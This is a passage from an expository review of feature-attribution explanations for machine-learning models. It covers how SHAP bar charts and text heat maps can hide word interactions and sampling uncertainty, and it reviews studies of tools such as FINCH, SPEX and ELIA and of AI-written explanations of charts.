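The sampling rules make the mistake easier to make. If the user selects nothing, the tool picks penguins at random from the whole dataset, 30 by default. If the selection is larger than the sample size, the tool samples at random from the selection. So someone who selects 50 penguins may get a summary that leaves out the penguin they are looking at.

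Users can also make the opposite mistake and split the sample too finely. Splitting by sex and island, for example, gives up to six subsets, and in a sample of ten penguins some of these might contain only one. The "mean" for male penguins on Torgersen island could then be the explanation for a single penguin.

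## What both displays leave out, and attempts to add it

Even a correct bar chart for a single penguin gives each feature only one number. It doesn't show which features work together, how precisely the software estimated the scores, or what the model would predict for a slightly different penguin. Text heat maps have the same gaps. Researchers have tried to fill them with new kinds of plots, intervals around the scores, and written explanations, but some of these additions are easy to misread.

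### A word that matters but scores zero

Suppose that a sentiment model gives these outputs, with negative numbers for a negative verdict:

| Text | Output |
| --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| good | +1 |
| not good | −1 |

The empty text is the baseline. The Shapley values for "not good" are averages over the two orders in which the words can arrive:

| Order | not | good |
| --- | --- | --- |
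| "not" before "good" | 0 | −1 |
| "good" before "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −1 | 0 |

The scores add up to the output of −1, as they should. But "good" has a score of zero, so it gets no bar in a chart and no colour in a heat map, just like a word the model ignores, though deleting it would change the output from −1 to 0. Its score is zero because "good" raises the output on its own and lowers it equally after "not", and the score averages the two effects. No colour scale or aggregation rule can recover these effects, because they cancel within a single word's score.

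*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a similar sentence to argue for Shapley values, in which "not" has almost no sentiment by itself, so a method that scored each word in isolation would miss its importance. The Shapley value gives "not" a large score, but "good" loses its score in the process.

One remedy is to treat "not good" as a single unit. Its score is then −1 − 0 = −1, and the whole phrase gets a bar or a strong colour. This describes the phrase well but hides that "good" is positive on its own. Someone also has to choose the phrase in advance. The tool by Boyle and colleagues lets users select the phrase with a mouse, but they have to suspect that the words belong together.

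An *interaction score* keeps the words separate and adds a number for the pair. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, define it as the joint effect of two features minus their individual effects:

$$v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\text{empty}) = -1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = -2$$

The full account is then 0 for "not", +1 for "good" and −2 for the pair, which again adds up to −1. The Shapley value splits the −2 equally between the two words, which is why "good" gets +1 − 1 = 0.

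Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Redundancy describes two words that repeat the same praise, but in "not good" the first word reverses the second. A reader who sees only an interaction of −2 can't tell which of these is happening.

The number of scores is a bigger problem for a display. SHAP's software divides the film review into 25 pieces, which form 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible groups of three. The *shapiq* library draws single features and pairs as a network, but nobody could read a network with 300 lines, so any display has to leave out most of the interactions.

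### Curves for interactions in a table

Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, built a tool for machine-learning experts that shows interactions as curves and adds one feature at a time. Their main example is a model that predicts how many bikes people will rent in a given hour. To explain a prediction for a winter weekend, the user takes three steps:

1. The user picks the hour of the day. A grey curve shows the average prediction for each hour, with peaks at rush hour.
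2. The user adds the weekend. A purple curve shows the averages for weekends only, where the rush-hour peaks give way to one in the afternoon.
3. The user adds winter. The old purple curve fades, a new one shows winter weekends, and colour fills the gap between the two.

A green vertical line marks the hour of the prediction. The user can keep adding features, but the plot shows at most three curves.

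An optional view splits the gap between the two curves into the feature's average effect and its interaction with the other features. Suppose the weekend curve is at 60 rentals at 8 a.m., and winter lowers the average prediction by 25 across all days and hours. A dotted line then marks 60 − 25 = 35. If the winter weekend curve is at 20, the remaining −15 is the interaction between winter and the other two features. A SHAP bar for winter would combine both effects in one number.

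FINCH averages the model's predictions for real rows that resemble the one in question, usually the most similar 5% and always at least 50. Because it doesn't alter any inputs, it avoids impossible combinations such as a July day in winter. But its curves also reflect whatever else those rows have in common. In a model of who survived the *Titanic*, the curve for first class differs from the one in a standard plot, and Kleinau and colleagues suggest that first-class passengers had other advantages too. The FINCH curve therefore doesn't show what the model would predict if only the passenger's class changed. The size of each gap also depends on which features the user added earlier.

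Five machine-learning experts tried FINCH and gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. All five struggled with the view that separates out the interaction, although three eventually felt they understood it. FINCH is meant to show interactions, so this is discouraging even for such a small group. Kleinau and colleagues showed FINCH's plots beside SHAP and standard plots in their case studies, but in the test with experts they did not compare it with another display or measure whether it helped anyone predict the model's output.

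### Highlighted groups of words

The closest equivalent for text is *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which looks odd because both words are negative. SPEX gives a positive score to the pair.

SPEX finds such groups by masking many combinations of words, running the model on each and fitting a formula made up of interactions. It relies on the assumption that only a few groups matter. SPEX chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so it can identify the important groups without trying all of them.

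The display is easiest to judge on an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and someone has to decide whether to pull a lever. In the altered version, it is heading *away* from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still got the answer wrong 92.1% of the time.

A heat map of SHAP scores marks both occurrences of "trolley" as pushing the model most towards the wrong answer. The SPEX version highlights a group of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers think the model may have been reacting to the familiar trolley problem. The group supports this better than separate words do, because the combination is typical of that problem. This is still a hypothesis, which someone could test by replacing "trolley" with "cart" and running the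 model again.

Highlighting works well when one group dominates. In another example with 128 sentences, SPEX picked out the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Showing several overlapping groups would require several colours or copies of the text. The researchers acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow and that the visualisation needs more work. They report no user study.

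The method also requires many runs of the model, about 38,000 for 1,000 words by the researchers' formula. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces that number by using the fact that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

Another approach shows phrases inside phrases. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduced HEDGE, which repeatedly splits a text where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. "Not good" would stay together until a late split, so the reader could see a score for the phrase and then for each word. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), HEDGE showed that one model misclassified a text because it didn't capture the interaction between "never" and "fails". However, HEDGE only groups neighbouring words, so it couldn't isolate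 four words scattered across a puzzle.

The choice of formula also affects which groups a reader sees. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several definitions of an interaction on a film review that ends "completely blown away". Three of them give the pair "blown" and "away" similar scores (0.293, 0.318 and 0.345). But the next highest score is for the single word "time" under one definition and for the pair "the" and "first" under another. "Blown away" is clearly a unit for this model, but "the first" may score highly only because of the formula.

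### Scores that change from run to run

Calculating exact scores for "not good" took four outputs. A review split into 25 pieces would need 2²⁵, or about 34 million, so software usually estimates the scores. KernelSHAP fits them to a sample of the possible coalitions (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, 2026), and LIME also works from a random sample. Running either method again with a new sample gives somewhat different scores for the same model and input. For tree-based models, however, a special version of SHAP can calculate the scores exactly.

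Suppose the software estimates the score of "good" from random orders of the two words. Each order gives either +1 or −1, and the true score is 0. The average over 100 orders then has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so one run might give +0.12 and the next −0.08. The bar would switch sides and the word would change colour, although the true score is the same. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

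Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that report the uncertainty in each score. These versions give each score a probability distribution, which narrows as the software tries more altered inputs. From this distribution they calculate a *credible interval*, a range that contains the score with, say, 95% probability if the method's assumptions hold. They also estimate how many more altered inputs the software would need to narrow the interval to a chosen width.

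Intervals limit what a sorted bar chart can claim. Take three hypothetical scores from a loan model:

| Feature | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Debt | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Income ranks first in the chart, but if the errors are independent, there is only about an 80% chance that it really scores higher than debt, so another run could easily reverse them. Both almost certainly score higher than age. The chart therefore supports the claim that income and debt mattered more than age, but not that income mattered most.

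Readers can't settle such questions by checking whether two intervals overlap. If debt scored 0.20 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.26, its interval would still overlap income's. But if the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero. The errors are often related because the scores come from the same sample, so the software should calculate the interval for the difference directly.

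An uncertainty interval is easy to add to a bar as a thin line across its end, but a coloured word has no room for one. If a designer faded the uncertain words instead, readers could mistake them for words with small scores, which already have pale colours.

An interval also covers only some of the ways a score can mislead. It can show that the software needs a larger sample, and the Bayesian methods also estimate how badly their linear formula fits the model near the input. But an interval doesn't show how the scores would change with a different baseline. With enough samples, the interval for "good" would narrow around zero, and a reader would be even more confident that the word didn't matter.

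### Three models with the same bars

Exact scores don't solve this problem either. All three of these models give "not good" the same output and the same Shapley values:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output for the empty text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for "not" | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Output for "good" | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output for "not good" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Score of "not"** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
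| **Score of "good"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting "good" | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Interaction score | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Deleting "good" raises the output of Model 1, has no effect on Model 2 and lowers the output of Model 3. The bar charts and heat maps for the three models are identical, so even a skilled reader could not use them to tell the models apart.

The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier with house prices, gives a similar result for features that can vary continuously. Suppose a rule uses attribution scores to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the predicted chance of a loan. The rule has one success rate for cases where the right answer is yes and another for cases where it is no. According to the theorem, the rates a rule can guarantee for every possible model add up to at most 100%. A rule that is certain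 to catch at least 90% of the real effects therefore can't guarantee to recognise more than 10% of the cases without one, which is no better than ignoring the chart and answering yes at random 90% of the time.

The theorem covers flexible models, such as neural networks, when they are explained by additive methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which aren't additive. It also assumes the reader knows nothing else about the model. SHAP scores may be a better guide to a typical model than to the worst case, but a user who sees only the chart can't tell whether their model is typical.

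Interaction scores distinguish the three models. Muschalik and colleagues note that a complete set of them, covering groups of every size, reproduces the model's output for every combination of features. For a two-word text, the set therefore gives the output after any deletion. It doesn't show what would happen if the writer replaced "good" with "great", and a complete set is impractical to compute for a long text.

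### AI-written text beside a chart

Adding interactions and intervals makes a chart more complicated, and many people already misread the simple version. Another option is to explain the chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to write explanations for seven visualisations. Four of these showed why a model made a single prediction: a text heat map, a LIME chart, a SHAP chart and a heat map of a circuit board. The other three described a model's general behaviour. Each explanation covered what the visualised model was for, how to read the chart and what it showed in this case.

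The researchers recruited 128 people, who rated all seven visualisations twice, once with the text and once without. Half saw the text in the first round and half in the second. The ratings were on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Chart only | Chart and text | Estimated gain | Gain in first round only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 (p < 0.001) | +0.35 (p = 0.004) |
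| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 (p < 0.001) | +0.10 (p = 0.40) |

The last column compares people who had not yet seen the other version. The gain in perceived understanding is just as large there, so that result is fairly well supported. The gain in trust is too small to distinguish from chance. This first-round estimate uses half the data, so it is imprecise and doesn't contradict the main one. But the evidence for higher trust depends on people who rated the same charts with and without the text, and some of them may have rated a chart lower because it lacked a text they had seen earlier.

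Neither rating measures comprehension. Participants were not asked what the charts showed or to make any predictions. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

The time people spent on each page is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The text for the circuit board had about 200 words, which most people need nearly a minute to read. Yet the median time on that page, including the ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 without it. At least half the participants can't have read it all, but this visualisation had the largest gain in perceived understanding (+0.53). Perhaps they skimmed it for the one sentence they needed, or simply having an explanation reassured them. In an earlier study with 63 people and texts by an older model,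 the median time across all the pages nearly doubled, from 21 to 41 seconds, and the gains were slightly larger.

The texts also weren't neutral. The researchers prompted the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy and to present the chart as a tool for supporting decisions. The circuit-board text ended with a statement that such heat maps had made inspectors more accurate. The gains remained (+0.33 and +0.22) when the researchers left out the three visualisations whose texts mentioned performance, but they had used the same prompt for the other texts.

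The text heat map's ratings rose least, by 0.19 for understanding and 0.14 for trust. This doesn't show that heat maps benefit less from an explanation, because participants gave this heat map the highest ratings of the seven visualisations, which left less room for improvement, and the differences between the visualisations were not significant.

### The same scores as a chart and as sentences

Truss and colleagues added words to a chart. To find out whether words work better than a chart, a study has to present the same scores both ways. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, did this with QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students on fictitious patients, using three explanations:

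- a bar chart of SHAP scores
- a bar chart of *occlusion* scores, which show how much the risk would change if one feature took the value of a healthy 40-year-old and everything else stayed the same
- the same occlusion scores as a list of sentences, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%"

Each person saw the SHAP chart and one of the other two. These are the average ratings of how well people felt they understood the explanation, from 0 to 10:

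| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public felt they understood the sentences better than a chart of the same scores (p = 0.03). The medical students showed no such preference (p = 0.84). In both groups, the sentences did better than the SHAP chart, but the two differed in the scores they presented as well as in format.

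The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.009), while the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.035). Neither group clearly trusted the sentences more or less than the occlusion chart, which showed the same scores. Designers therefore can't assume that people will trust a format more if they find it clearer.

Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension. On a new page, participants had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converting the study's odds into percentages gives these estimates for a typical participant:

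| | SHAP | Occlusion (both formats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the 39% is reliably better than guessing. Most people could still find the most important feature, so they could tell which bar or number was largest but didn't know what it measured. Many of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed had the same problem.

The result also suggests that a written definition may not be enough to make people understand the percentages. Every explanation, including the charts, came with a short text defining them, which participants saw just before the question. The test descriptions were worded differently, and the researchers suspect that the task was too hard. But people who had understood the definition should have recognised a reworded version more often than participants did. Rago and colleagues combined the two occlusion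 formats for this test, so it doesn't show whether the sentences improved people's understanding or only made them feel that they understood more.

### Errors that the text adds

The sentences in the cancer study are accurate, but they invite a mistake. For one patient with a risk of 31.9%, the six sentences list these changes:

30.8 + 28.7 + 22.1 + 17.7 + 11.3 − 2.2 ≈ 108

The scores add up to more than three times the whole risk. Occlusion scores aren't additive, and here the symptoms reinforce each other, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk. Yet a list of causes with a percentage for each looks like a breakdown of the whole risk. The word "increased" is also ambiguous. Without difficulty in swallowing, the patient's risk would be about 1.1%, but someone who read "increased this risk by 30.793%" as a relative change would think it was about 24%.

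When an AI model writes the text, it can also misdescribe the chart. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool in which one model describes heat maps of another model's token scores. The software then breaks each description into claims and checks them against the scores. Of 204 claims about three kinds of attribution score, 23 failed this check.

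The 89% pass rate applies to single claims, and a description contains several. The example in the paper has seven. If errors were independent, about 44% of seven-claim descriptions (0.89⁷) would pass on every claim, so more than half would contain at least one that failed.

Passing the check doesn't make a claim true, either. According to the description in the example, the word "The" was important because it "set the formal tone". The software marked this as verified because the word's average score was above a threshold. That score shows that the word had some influence, but the writing model made up the reason. Unlike a heat map, a fluent text can give reasons like this without any evidence.

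Eidt and Feldhus also tested their tool on 18 computer science students. Students at every level of experience answered at least 95% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, which Eidt and Feldhus interpret as a sign that the explanations helped novices catch up. But nobody used the tool without the text, so the questions may have been easy.

Fixed sentence templates avoid invented reasons. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for images, adds up the Shapley values for each type of shape, picks up to three types with the highest totals and inserts them into prepared sentences. This keeps the text faithful to the scores, but not necessarily to the model. For "not good", a template would report that "good" had no influence on the verdict, which matches the word's score, even though deleting the word would change the model's output.
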